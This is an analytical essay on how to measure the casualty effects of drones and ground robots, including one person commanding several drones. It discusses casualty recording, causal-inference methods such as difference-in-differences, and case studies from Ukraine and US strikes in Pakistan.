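Double counting is a particular risk when drones work together. If one drone finds a soldier, a second attacks and a third films the aftermath, three recordings may show the same casualty. Suppose staff count 100 deaths in a month of video, but 20 are repeats and 10 are people who survived. The real number is 70. Staff can remove many repeats by matching times and positions, but a unit that gets credit for each hit has little reason to look for them. A unit that moves to one-to-many command may also send more drones after each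 target, and could then seem to kill more people only because more cameras recorded each strike.

### Who was a civilian?

Casualty recorders who agree on how many people died may still disagree about how many were civilians. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) often lacks the information to classify a victim, and it warns that leaving someone out of its civilian count does not mean it considers that person a fighter. When sources conflict about a victim's status, some recorders publish a range, while others follow the majority of sources or trust certain sources over the rest, according to Every Casualty's *Rules that casualty recorders apply to assigning status*.

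The civilian share of deaths can depend heavily on whether unidentified men are counted as fighters or civilians. If a strike campaign kills 60 known fighters, 10 known civilians and 30 unidentified men, counting the unidentified men as fighters makes civilians 10% of the dead, while counting them as civilians raises the share to 40%.

The long dispute over American drone strikes in Pakistan is largely about this problem. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, based in London, counted at least 430 strikes there between January 2004 and February 2020, and estimated that they killed 2,515 to 4,026 people, including 424 to 969 civilians. New America, an American think tank, counted 413 strikes between June 2004 and July 2018, with 2,366 to 3,702 people killed, including 245 to 303 civilians. The Bureau's totals are less than 10% higher than New America's, partly because it covers a longer period,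 but its upper figure for civilians is more than three times as high.

The US government's published figures are even lower, though they do not separate Pakistan from other countries. The Director of National Intelligence reported that 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria from 2009 to 2015 killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Non-combatants were about 3% to 4% of the dead. The two independent trackers' figures for strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia from 2009 to 2016 imply that civilians were about 7% to 15% of the dead.

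American officials said they had better evidence, including intercepted communications, video and informants, and that armed groups planted false stories in the local press. The trackers did rely heavily on news reports, many of which quoted anonymous officials. But officials in the Obama administration told the New York Times that the government counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence later proved them innocent. The Director of National Intelligence denied this. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the secret evidence, but such a rule would explain why the government counted far fewer civilian deaths than the trackers did, even though their totals were similar.

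### Which weapon, and how many machines

To link a casualty to a type of weapon, investigators look for evidence of what hit the victim. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) linked 3,030 civilian casualties to short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Its staff visited attack sites, interviewed survivors, witnesses and medical workers, and worked out where more than 100 Russian drone videos were filmed. Short-range drones are probably easier to identify than most weapons, because a survivor may have seen or heard one overhead, while an artillery crew fires from kilometres away.

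Some casualties are hard to classify by weapon. A drone can scatter landmines that kill someone days later, and a recorder must then choose between listing the death under drones or mines. If a drone spots a target for artillery, recorders will probably list the casualties under artillery, even though the drone made the attack possible. HRMMU's monthly updates put long-range drones and missiles in a single category, which accounted for 55% of civilian casualties in October 2026. The UN's global indicator on conflict deaths has no category for drones, so a death from a grenade dropped by one would presumably count under "heavy weapons and explosive munitions". Russian authorities don't consistently break down their casualty figures by weapon, so HRMMU could not separate out drone casualties inside Russia.

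Casualty records contain even less about how the attacker controlled the drone. Under OHCHR's guidance, every record should include the cause of death, such as the weapon used. The guidance lists "means and methods" only as desirable information and has no field for how autonomous a weapon was or how many machines its operator was running.

Investigators would struggle to record how a drone was controlled. A villager who sees a heavy bomber drone overhead cannot tell whether its pilot is flying four others, and investigators may find targeting software in a drone's wreckage without being able to tell whether it chose the target. The attacker's mission logs might contain both pieces of information, but armies rarely release even their video. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) could not review any footage from Ukrainian drones over occupied territory or Russia, because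 none was public.

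## What would show that one-person command caused a change?

The effect of one-to-many command on casualties is the difference between how many people were killed or wounded in a mission and how many would have been in the same mission under a different command arrangement. Even a perfect casualty count gives only the first number, so the second has to be estimated. If one commander sends five drones to deliver ammunition to a trench and the enemy wounds two members of the launch team, the effect depends on how many people the enemy would have wounded if five operators had flown the same drones that night.

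A simulation can run the same mission twice, but an army can't. Researchers have to compare averages over many missions or units instead. Let Y(1) be a unit's casualty rate under one-to-many command, and Y(0) its rate at the same time and place under one-to-one control. The average effect on the units that changed over is:

effect = average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among those units

For units that use unmanned systems commanded by one person, casualty records show Y(1), the casualties they had under that arrangement. Nobody can observe Y(0), the casualties the same units would have had without it, so researchers estimate it from other units. Much of the argument is about whether those other units are similar enough for a fair comparison.

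### Three groups

A sound test must compare soldiers who work without drones, units with one operator per drone, and units with one commander for several drones. In a hypothetical example, three similar groups supply positions at the front. The soldiers without drones suffer 10 casualties a month, the units with one operator per drone suffer 6, and the units with one commander for several drones suffer 5. Using drones then prevents four casualties a month, and having one person command several of them prevents one more.

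A study that left out the units under one-to-one control could make a harmful change look helpful. If those units had only 4 casualties a month, one-to-many command would still have half as many casualties as sending soldiers, but one more a month than the one-to-one control it replaced.

Chapa (2025) complains that research on drones keeps failing to ask "compared to what?" in a review of *The Legitimacy of Drone Warfare*, a book by Paul Lushenko and Shyam Raman. The book draws on a survey of 1,823 Americans and French people who judged imaginary drone strikes. Even the control group read about a drone strike, so, as Chapa points out, the survey can show how opinions vary with a strike's purpose, legal constraints and civilian victims, but not what difference the drone makes.

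The analysis should also split the one-to-many group by how units use the software, because some will use it to withdraw operators and others to fly more machines. If casualties fell in some units and rose in others, a test that combined them might show no average effect.

### Casualties per what?

Raw casualty totals are hard to compare when one unit fights more than another, so analysts divide them by some measure of activity. The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In this invented example, a brigade spends one month under each arrangement. A soldier-day exposed is one soldier within the enemy's reach for one day.

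| | One-to-one control | One-to-many command |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 100 | 300 |
| Strikes | 200 | 400 |
| Enemy casualties | 80 | 150 |
| Soldier-days exposed | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Own casualties | 8 | 12 |
| Own casualties per 100 missions | 8 | 4 |
| Own casualties per 100 strikes | 4 | 3 |
| Own casualties per 100 enemy casualties | 10 | 8 |
| Own casualties per 1,000 soldier-days exposed | 2 | 3 |

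One-to-many command halves casualties per mission, and casualties are also lower per strike and per enemy loss. But the brigade flies three times as many missions, and its soldiers are in more danger on each day near the front. A commander with a fixed list of missions would care most about casualties per mission, while a soldier in the brigade would care about the daily risk.

The rate per soldier-day exposed can also mislead, because one-to-many command may change who is exposed. Suppose the brigade had instead pulled most of its operators back, cutting exposure from 4,000 soldier-days to 1,000 and casualties from 8 to 3. The rate would rise from 2 to 3 per 1,000 soldier-days, although five fewer people got hurt. The safest denominator for a side's own losses is one that the command arrangement can't alter, such as the days served by everyone in the unit, near the front or not.

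American researchers disagreed over a similar question about armoured trucks, though these carry people and so are only a parallel case. Breaking Defense (2012) reported a Pentagon figure that troops in MRAPs, heavy vehicles built to withstand mines, were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion than troops in Humvees. But two economists found no large fall in deaths beyond what factory-armoured Humvees had already achieved.

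The two findings are compatible. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2013), in *A comment on evaluating the cost-effectiveness of armored tactical wheeled vehicles*, agree that a heavier truck protects its passengers better when a bomb goes off. But insurgents may have responded by attacking soldiers on foot, and soldiers who felt safer may have taken more risks. A death rate per explosion leaves out both changes, so Rohlfs and Sullivan measured all the deaths in each unit. Deaths per drone strike would have the same weakness if having one person command many drones led to more strikes or changed how the enemy responded.

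### Difference-in-differences

Once researchers have a rate, they can compare how much it changed in units that adopted a system with how much it changed in units that did not. This method is called difference-in-differences. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as arguably the most popular method for studies that can't run an experiment.

Say that units which adopt one-to-many command fall from 8 casualties per 1,000 soldier-days to 5. That looks like an improvement of 3. Over the same months, though, similar units that keep one operator per machine fall from 8 to 6, perhaps because the enemy is short of shells. The estimate subtracts their change from that of the adopters:

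(5 − 8) − (6 − 8) = −3 − (−2) = −1

One-to-many command therefore prevented an estimated 1 casualty per 1,000 soldier-days, and the other 2 would have disappeared anyway.

The calculation assumes "parallel trends", meaning that the adopters would also have improved by 2 without the new system. The two groups don't have to start at the same level, so the result would be the same if the comparison units had gone from 12 to 10. But nobody can observe how the adopters would have done without the system. If they would have improved by 3 anyway, the true effect is zero, and if they would have improved by 4, the new system caused one additional casualty.

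Researchers usually check whether the groups' casualties followed similar trends in the months before adoption. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences*, warn that these checks often have too little data to detect a difference, so passing one is weak evidence that the trends match. They describe an alternative, which assumes that the trends differ after adoption by no more than they ever did before it. If the groups' earlier changes differed by at most 0.5 casualties, the system prevented between 0.5 and 1.5. If they differed by up to 2, the system could have prevented as many as 3 casualties or caused as many as 1.

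Chance adds more uncertainty. With 10,000 soldier-days in each group in each period, the example has 80, 50, 80 and 60 casualties. Random variation alone then gives the estimated effect a 95% range from about 4 casualties prevented to 2 caused per 1,000 soldier-days. Distinguishing an effect of 1 casualty per 1,000 soldier-days from zero would take over 100,000 soldier-days per group per period, for instance 1,200 soldiers in each group followed for three months before the change and three months after. One shell can hit a whole crew, so real casualties come in clusters and a real study would need even more soldier-days.

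A gradual introduction also creates a problem if researchers compare late adopters with early ones. In this example, every unit would have 8 deaths per period without the system. Unit A adopts it first and falls from 8 to 7, then to 5 with practice. Unit B adopts it one period later and falls from 8 to 7 as A falls from 7 to 5. Subtracting A's change from B's gives (7 − 8) − (5 − 7) = +1, which would make the system look harmful to B even though it helped both units. Roth and colleagues recommend comparing each new adopter only with units that have not adopted yet.

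The armoured trucks are an example of what researchers can learn from a staged introduction. Rohlfs and Sullivan (2011), in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas U.S. Army Operations*, followed 424 US Army units over 71 months as the Army replaced light trucks with protected ones and then with very heavy ones. Their preferred calculations allowed for lasting differences between units, and some also allowed for the state of the fighting in each province in each month. Army casualties peaked in month 38 and then dropped fast. The heavy trucks began to arrive in large numbers only after month 42, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to them a decline that had already begun.

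For infantry, replacing 100 light trucks with protected ones was associated with 0.04 to 0.43 fewer deaths a month, although most of those estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance. The very heavy trucks did no better than the protected ones. This may be partly because they arrived in a quiet period, when there were few deaths to prevent, and Rohlfs and Sullivan suggest that they might have been worth their cost in fiercer fighting. An army that tested one-to-many command on a calm stretch of front could likewise find no effect and learn little about how it would do elsewhere.

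### Better units, easier missions and an enemy that adapts

New equipment tends to go to units that are already good. Ukraine has made this a policy for drones in general. Its units earn points for verified hits on Russian soldiers and equipment, and spend the points on more drones in an online market. "The more you destroy, the more you receive," Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the agency behind the scheme, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Janes published figures for a single month, May, in which one unit earned 101,074 of the 914,101 points awarded, or about 11%.

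Difference-in-differences can account for a unit that is always better than the rest by the same amount, but not for one that is improving faster. A Ukrainian soldier told Forces News (*Inside military marketplace helping Ukraine replenish its frontline more quickly*) that the points system helps the most effective units attract investment and better people. Such a unit might suffer fewer casualties the next year because of its recruits, and a researcher could easily attribute the drop to its drones.

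Headquarters may instead send a new system to units that have just had a terrible month. Their casualties will probably fall the next month with or without it, because terrible months are usually followed by more ordinary ones.

Researchers can also run out of units to compare. About 95% of Ukraine's drone units already use deliveries from the points scheme, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's “points-for-kills” procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front*, and the few that don't are unlikely to be typical. If one-to-many software spread as widely, researchers would have only a short time to compare units that use it with similar units that don't yet have it.

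Different missions are another source of bias. One-to-many command suits long flights along planned routes, which may be less dangerous for the crew than close support of an assault. Suppose easy missions result in 1 casualty per 100 and hard ones in 10 per 100, under either type of command. If 80% of one-to-many missions are easy and 80% of one-to-one missions are hard, the averages are 2.8 and 8.2 casualties per 100 missions. One-to-many command would appear to prevent two thirds of casualties even though it had no effect. Comparing easy missions with easy and hard with hard would remove the error, but this requires records of each mission's difficulty.

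Unmanned systems may also change which missions a unit takes on. Rohlfs and Sullivan found that tank and cavalry units that received better-protected trucks drove them more and used their tanks and other heavy vehicles less. Deaths in those units seem, if anything, to have risen. The change of mission was part of the trucks' effect, so a study that compared only identical missions would have missed that part of the effect.

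The enemy also adapts. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, a study of the US drone programme in Pakistan, links the programme to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month in the affected area. Much of the drop came from insurgents changing their behaviour because they expected strikes, rather than from the damage the strikes did, so a count of deaths per strike would have missed much of the programme's effect.

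If the enemy attacks elsewhere instead, the comparison group suffers. Suppose Russian troops avoid a sector with many coordinated drones and attack the neighbouring one, so that the figure for the comparison units in the earlier example falls only from 8 to 7. The estimated effect becomes (5 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −2, twice as large as before. The adopters have done no better, but some of the harm has moved to the neighbouring sector and now counts as a benefit.

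Failed missions often go unrecorded. According to the President of Ukraine's website, drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in one year, and there is a record of each strike. But units earn points for hits, so they have less reason to document a mission in which jamming brought down five drones and shellfire wounded the crew. These missing records matter more when one person commands several drones, because a single lost link or distracted commander can spoil several flights at once.

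### The "near certainty" rule in Pakistan

One study, *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), tried to measure how many lives the United States saved by changing its rules for approving drone strikes in Pakistan. It did not examine one person commanding many machines, but it faced most of the same difficulties. The earlier standard, "reasonable certainty", had allowed for some civilian casualties. Under the new one, officials could approve a strike only with "near certainty" that they had identified the target and that no civilians would die.

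President Obama announced the rule in May 2013, but the researchers set its start at July 2011, after former officials told them it had taken effect well before the announcement. They fitted one trend line to monthly civilian deaths before July 2011 and another to those after it, and treated the gap between the lines at that date as the rule's effect. This design, called regression discontinuity in time, assumes that little else changes from one month to the next, so the months just before that date can show what would have happened without the rule.

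The researchers estimate that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or 2 per strike. Using the midpoint of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's low and high casualty figures, they found that civilian deaths averaged 11.9 a month before July 2011 and 1.7 afterwards. They found no similarly abrupt change in the number of strikes, combatant deaths or the weather, which counts against some rival explanations.

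Civilian deaths clearly fell, but the evidence that the rule caused a sudden drop of 12 a month is weaker. The researchers chose July 2011 partly because a statistical search of the casualty data found a break there. Such a search tends to find a break even in a gradual decline, which makes a test for a jump at the same point too easy to pass. The strictest of their three calculations also misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. If the rule had no effect, a jump this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time with 22 months of data on each side of the cut-off. With 48 months, the estimated jump is smaller, at 8.5 deaths, and one that large would appear by chance about 14% of the time.

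The study also has no comparison group. The researchers write that they would have preferred a difference-in-differences design, but Afghanistan was the only plausible comparison and the data were too poor. Anything else that changed around mid-2011 could therefore explain the change. They acknowledge that militants may have changed their behaviour, and that the United States had already killed the most dangerous ones.

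Strikes fell from 5.2 a month before the cut-off to 3.2 after it, so some of the monthly fall in civilian deaths reflects fewer strikes. Dividing the paper's totals gives 2.3 civilian deaths per strike before and 0.5 after, which is still a very large fall (77%, compared with 86% per month). But when the researchers looked for a sudden jump in the data on individual strikes, they found none. That weakens the case that the rule caused the fall, because the rule was supposed to change how officials judged each strike.

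They also estimate that the rule saved 320 civilians in total. For each later strike, they took the civilian toll of randomly drawn strikes from earlier in Obama's presidency and subtracted the actual deaths. This attributes the whole improvement to the rule, including any part that better intelligence or different targets would have brought anyway.

Chapa accepts the 2011 date and calls it a major contribution, but he objects to the claims Lushenko and Raman later based on the estimate. Their book puts the number of lives saved at 284 and, assuming that each civilian death creates 20 terrorists, claims that the rule kept up to 6,000 Pakistanis from becoming radicalised. Chapa traced that ratio to a slide in a US Army colonel's presentation about insurgents in Afghanistan, which gave no source for the number.

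Lushenko, Raman and Kreps write in *How to Avoid Civilian Casualties During Drone Strikes* that reducing civilian deaths in US counterterrorism strikes involves no trade-off with military necessity. Their evidence can't support so strong a claim, because they did not measure later militant attacks or casualties among American troops. The rule probably did save civilians, given how far deaths per strike fell and what officials said about the change in procedure, but how many it saved is uncertain.

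### Records for a staged introduction

No army can equip all its units at once, so one that adopts one-to-many command will have to do it in stages. If it draws lots among similar units that are ready for the system to decide which get it first, the units that wait become a fair comparison group. Commanders who want to give priority to the sector in most danger can still draw lots among the units within it. The units in the draw should already use the machines under one-to-one control, or the test will mix the effect of the command arrangement with that of the machines. Some units that work without machines would form a third group.

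The army would then need casualty records for each unit from many months before the change, to show whether early and late adopters had similar casualty trends. The records should cover everyone in the unit and all causes of death or injury, because fewer casualties among drone operators could come with more among the infantry they support. The army would also need the same records for neighbouring units, in case the enemy shifts its attacks to them.

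Crews should open a log for each mission before launch, so that failed missions are recorded too. They should enter the task, the place, the expected danger and the command arrangement. During the mission, software could record how many machines each person was commanding at each moment, when links failed, when someone took manual control, and whether the commander approved each attack or only supervised it. Crews should also list everyone who was within the enemy's reach and for how long, including the people who carry batteries, drive and stand guard.

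Even basic records can be missing or inaccurate. Rohlfs and Sullivan found that soldiers had not accurately recorded how many vehicles they had or how far they drove them. The researchers had to guess where a unit was from where its members had been killed or hurt, and in 22% of cases they could not locate it. Some heavy trucks had also reached units outside the army's main tracking system.

Units assigned by lottery to one-to-many command will sometimes go back to one operator per machine when a mission gets difficult. The analysis should still count those missions as one-to-many. Otherwise the hardest missions would count as one-to-one, and one-to-many command would look safer than it was.

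Measuring the effect on civilian deaths would require the army to record the time and coordinates of every strike and let outside investigators match those records to their own casualty files. The investigators should classify each victim before they learn how many machines the commander was running, so that their opinion of the system can't influence whom they count as a civilian.

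## Do unmanned systems reduce a force's own losses?

An unmanned system protects its own side's soldiers when it does a dangerous task they would otherwise do. Ukraine now uses ground robots on a large scale to carry supplies and bring back the wounded, and occasionally to hold positions or attack. In most reports that describe how Ukrainian troops control these robots, each robot has its own operator or a crew of several people. The robots' record is therefore evidence about unmanned systems in general, but hardly any of it is about one person commanding several machines.

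The number of casualties a robot mission prevents among the people who do such work depends on four quantities:

casualties prevented per mission = s × n × r − c

Here s is the chance that soldiers would have done the task without the robot, n is the number of soldiers' trips the robot replaces, r is a soldier's risk of death or injury on each trip, and c is the average number of casualties per mission among the people who run the robot.

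In an invented example, a mission done without robots takes two soldiers' trips, each with a 1% risk of a casualty, and robot crews suffer 3 casualties per 1,000 missions. If soldiers would otherwise have done 60% of the robots' missions, each robot mission prevents 0.6 × 2 × 0.01 − 0.003 = 0.009 casualties on average, or 900 over 100,000 missions. If soldiers would have done only 10%, each robot mission adds 0.001 casualties, or 100 over 100,000 missions.

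The formula leaves out people who benefit from a task that would otherwise go undone, such as a wounded soldier nobody else could have reached. For evacuation, this may be the larger benefit.

### Supply runs

Moving supplies becomes more dangerous closer to the front. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how trucks unload in the rear, pickups take the goods further, all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles come next, and soldiers carry the loads the last stretch on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. Ground robots mostly work on this last stretch, where the risk to ordinary vehicles is too high.

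Ukrainian forces carried out more than 100,000 supply and evacuation missions with unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs) between the start of 2026 and 20 August, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026). The monthly number rose from 7,511 in January to 19,969 in July. It reached 25,143 in August, according to ministry figures in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* by UNITED24 Media, a state-backed outlet.

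Part of that growth may come from better reporting. In June, the defence minister said that the number of units reporting robot missions had risen from 117 to 230 in five months, according to *Ground-based robotic systems carry out more than 50,000 logistics, evacuation missions*, from the state news agency Ukrinform. That is a rise of 97%, while monthly missions rose 87% between January and May, so missions per reporting unit hardly changed. Some of the additional units had probably just received robots, but others may have already had them and only begun to report. Units have a reason to report, because they can order more robots through the points scheme that verifies their results.

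The 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a battalion of ground robots, has published more detail than most. Bidochko writes that about 95% of its robots' tasks are supply or evacuation and 2% are combat. The robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. An officer of the battalion told Kyiv Post in 2025 that they delivered ten tons in a typical week, or a little over 40 tons a month, which falls between those two figures.

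One robot mission can replace many trips on foot. One Ukrainian brigade's robots carry up to 450 pounds (about 200 kilograms) per mission, according to *Networked for War*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy. At that load, moving 300 tons takes 1,500 missions. If a soldier can carry 20 kilograms on top of a weapon and armour, it would take 15,000 trips on foot. Counting one soldier spared per robot mission could therefore be too low.

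But soldiers would not have made all those trips. Much of the load might have gone by pickup or motorcycle, which exposes fewer people per ton than carrying it on foot. Some might have gone by heavy drone, in which case using a ground robot instead saved no soldier a trip. Heavy drones already deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions. Some of the 300 tons is also probably additional cargo. Bidochko notes that units under constant drone attack have to scatter and dig in, so they need more batteries, jamming equipment and building materials than before.

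Officers often report the percentage of deliveries made by robots. Bidochko reports that ground robots handle up to 90% of deliveries in the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment. In the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*, a colonel puts the figure for another brigade at 70%. Soldiers' trips may have fallen by less than these percentages if total deliveries grew. For example, if a brigade used to move 100 tons a month with soldiers and now moves 300 tons, 70% of it by robot, soldiers still move 90 tons.

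Sometimes a robot makes a delivery that people have stopped making. In Euromaidan Press' *Glovo on maxxed-out settings*, a platoon commander in the robot company of Ukraine's 42nd brigade says nobody had been able to get provisions to one position for 10 days until the company's robots brought 200 kilograms. In the formula, s for that mission is close to zero, because no soldier was making the trip. The delivery helped the soldiers in the position, who might otherwise have gone hungry or had to leave across the same dangerous ground.

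### Bringing back the wounded

Attempts to rescue one wounded soldier can hurt several others. *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine's Frontline*, from the American think tank CEPA, describes a drone that hit an armoured vehicle on its way to a casualty and killed the driver. Six more soldiers were injured in later attempts to reach the same person. Because evacuation is so dangerous, the wounded wait a week on average, according to one of CEPA's interviewees, and some wait a month. Some have died waiting, even with intravenous fluids and pain relief.

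The best-known robotic rescue also took repeated attempts. A Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. Bidochko, relying on the Ukrainian military's own news outlet, reports that the Russians destroyed the first six ground robots sent to get him, and that the seventh brought him back alive after a 64-kilometre mission. The Modern War Institute says the 1st Medical Battalion rescued him with a robot called Maul, but places him 64 kilometres inside Russian-held territory. Bidochko's version is easier to believe, because the other would require a round trip of at least 128 kilometres.

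How many lives this saved depends on what the battalion would have done without robots. If it would have sent soldiers, the robots may have spared several rescuers, as the seven casualties in CEPA's example suggest. If it would have given up, the robots spared no rescuers but probably saved the man. The estimate shouldn't count both six rescue teams and the survivor, because few commanders would send a seventh team after losing six. At the base price of about $22,000 that Kyiv Post gives for the 3rd Assault Brigade's machines, the six lost robots would have cost around $130,000.

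In March 2026, commanders near Pokrovsk judged a route to a wounded soldier too heavily mined and exposed for an ordinary vehicle, so they sent a Bizon robot, which covered about 12 kilometres each way in 12 hours. Bidochko reports that a drone hit the robot and that it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. The robot may have replaced stretcher-bearers on foot, or a longer wait, but it did not replace a vehicle crew, because commanders had already ruled out a vehicle.

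The 3rd Assault Brigade says robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations of wounded and dead soldiers. People presumably did this work before, so it is probably where the brigade's robots replace soldiers most directly. When a robot retrieves a body, the only lives it can save are those of the people who would otherwise have gone. The 42nd brigade's robot company had recovered three wounded soldiers and two dead ones.

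It is harder to establish whether robots improve wounded soldiers' chances of survival, partly because successful rescues get more publicity than failed ones. A robot can set out when no crew would risk the trip, which shortens the wait. But the Bizon averaged about two kilometres an hour, and a patient alone on a robot has nobody to stop new bleeding or clear a blocked airway.

Even a complete list of evacuations could mislead, because it leaves out soldiers who died before help came. Suppose 100 soldiers are wounded and 30 die before a robot arrives. If it evacuates the other 70, it might deliver 68 alive, a survival rate of 97%. A faster robot that arrived while all 100 were alive might deliver 90 alive. Its survival rate would be 90%, although it saved 22 more people. A fair comparison has to include everyone wounded and match them by the severity of their wounds.

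### One robot at a crossroads

Holding a forward position is dangerous because soldiers have to stay there for days or weeks within the enemy's reach. In 2025, a Ukrainian robot armed with a heavy machine gun defended a road junction for 45 days. A spokesperson for the 3rd Army Corps called it Ukraine's "first fully robotic defensive operation of a position", according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026).

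More than one machine and apparently more than one person held the line, though the story often suggests otherwise. Washington Technology mentions a single operator about 10 kilometres away, but ArmyInform, the Ukrainian military's news outlet, credits several "operators" in a secure shelter, all from a ground-robot unit called NC13, in *Our terminator* (2025). Drones also watched the area continuously and passed targets to the robot's operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). This probably took several drones, because a small drone cannot stay in the air for long.

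The robot also needed people nearer the front. Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026) reports that NC13's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Business Insider a crew serviced it every two days, about 4 kilometres from the line of contact. The work took about four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries. Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* reports that the robot drove to the junction each day and withdrew to cover each evening.

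Even so, the arrangement probably reduced the danger a great deal. Zinkevych told the manufacturer that the robot replaced an infantry team, and ArmyInform reports no losses among personnel. Three infantry soldiers at the junction for 45 days would have been exposed for 135 soldier-days. Two people servicing the robot for four hours on each of 22 visits would have been exposed for about 7. If two operators were also within the enemy's reach the whole time, they would add another 90, but a day in a shelter 10 kilometres back is much less dangerous than a day at a contested junction.

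These team sizes are guesses, and the other details come from the corps, its commander and the manufacturer. Zinkevych was raising money for his unit and called such robots "the most profitable investment". Armies also rarely publicise robots that fail within days. One success shows that a robot can do this job under some conditions, but knowing how often it works would require the outcomes of many attempts.

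Other units may have no infantry team for a robot to replace. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reports from interviews with commanders that frontline brigades often have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should, and some have 30%. In some places, at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres of front. A robot that covers a gap where nobody would have stood spares no soldier at that spot, but it may still protect the soldiers on either side, whom the enemy could otherwise attack from behind.

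A force's losses also depend on where replaced soldiers go next. The 3rd Army Corps wants to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026, its commander told Reuters in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*. If those soldiers get more time to rest in the rear, they will be less exposed to danger. A corps as short of people as Livingstone describes might instead send them to another dangerous position, which could help the soldiers already there but would not make those transferred much safer.

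### Attacking without infantry

Robots are seldom used to attack. By early September 2026, Ukrainian soldiers had carried out "dozens" of robot assaults, according to UNITED24 Media, compared with more than 111,000 robot missions since January. But infantry assaults cause the attackers so many casualties that robot assaults could account for a disproportionate share of the casualties robots prevent. For example, if each supply mission prevents 0.01 casualties and each robot assault prevents one, 20 assaults would prevent 20 casualties and 950 supply missions would prevent 9.5.

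In one attack in the Kharkiv region, unmanned systems seem to have replaced soldiers who would otherwise have gone. According to a brigade statement in Ukrainform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*, neighbouring units had tried several times to take the Russian positions and failed. NC13 then struck them with small drones and explosive-laden ground robots. One Russian soldier surrendered as another robot approached his bunker, and drones guided the survivors to Ukrainian lines. The brigade reports no casualties of its own. Since other units had already attacked, more infantry attempts were likely, though the statement does not give the number of people those units had lost.

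Robots have also taken over at least part of a task from commandos. In August 2024, Ukrainian special forces crossed the Black Sea to raid Kinburn Spit, fought there and withdrew. Bidochko writes that in July 2026 the 123rd Brigade used an unmanned boat to land a ground robot armed with a machine gun on the same spit. No soldier had to land, but one robot may not have been able to do everything the commandos did.

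"Without infantry" usually describes only the first part of an assault. Reuters found on its visit to NC13 that ground robots cannot clear a trench or a building as an infantry team can. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that soldiers went in to secure a position captured after an attack with 50 aerial drones and an unknown number of ground robots. In UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine Erased an Entire Russian Unit*, operators guided a single robot more than 20 kilometres to its target, and infantry moved in after the attack. These soldiers were safer because they faced few or no defenders, but they still had to cross open ground and then stay within range of enemy drones.

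Robotic assaults can require many people. The Khartiia corps of Ukraine's National Guard said that none of its people set foot on the battlefield when its machines destroyed a Russian position near Kupiansk. *Ukraine Clears Russian Position Near Kupiansk Using Only Robots, Video* (Khomenko, 2026) reports that the corps also said "dozens" of its members worked on the operation. They included planners, scouts, operators, engineers, mechanics and communications specialists. Most of them were probably much safer than an assault team would have been, but the operation was far from one person commanding a robot force.

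The largest robotic assault so far was reported in early November 2026. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions near Lyman, in the Donetsk region, according to Russian Telegram channels cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Eighteen carried two anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were rolling bombs.

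The attack failed. Russian sources say their forces stopped the robots with exploding drones and bombs dropped from the air. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, accepts that "the Russian drones won this time". The Russian sources have an interest in claiming a victory, but they also called the attack worrying, and the Ukrainian coverage contains no claim that the robots took the position.

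The Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal points out that no Ukrainian infantry died in the attack, because none took part. If the corps would otherwise have sent a platoon of 28 soldiers against the same drones, the robots may have prevented heavy losses. But a commander may well order an attack with machines that would be too risky with people. In that case the robots saved no lives, because the alternative was no attack. And if infantry later have to take the same positions, the failed attack will only have postponed their losses, unless it weakened the defenders.

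Neither Defense Express nor 24 Kanal reports how many people controlled the 28 robots. If each robot had its own operator, the assault needed at least 28 operators, plus the people who armed the robots and brought them forward. Reuters saw NC13's operators at work "controllers in hand", which suggests that the corps normally steers its robots by hand. However, 24 Kanal links the assault to a tactic in which large drones drop ground robots behind Russian lines, and the robots then drive to their targets by themselves. Some of the 28 may have needed little steering, but there is no evidence that one person commanded them all.

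### Does every mission save a life?

Ukrainian officials tend to equate missions with lives saved. The defence ministry says each of the 100,000 missions represents soldiers' "lives potentially saved". 404 Media reports that President Zelenskyy went further when the three-month total passed 22,000 missions, saying that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times".

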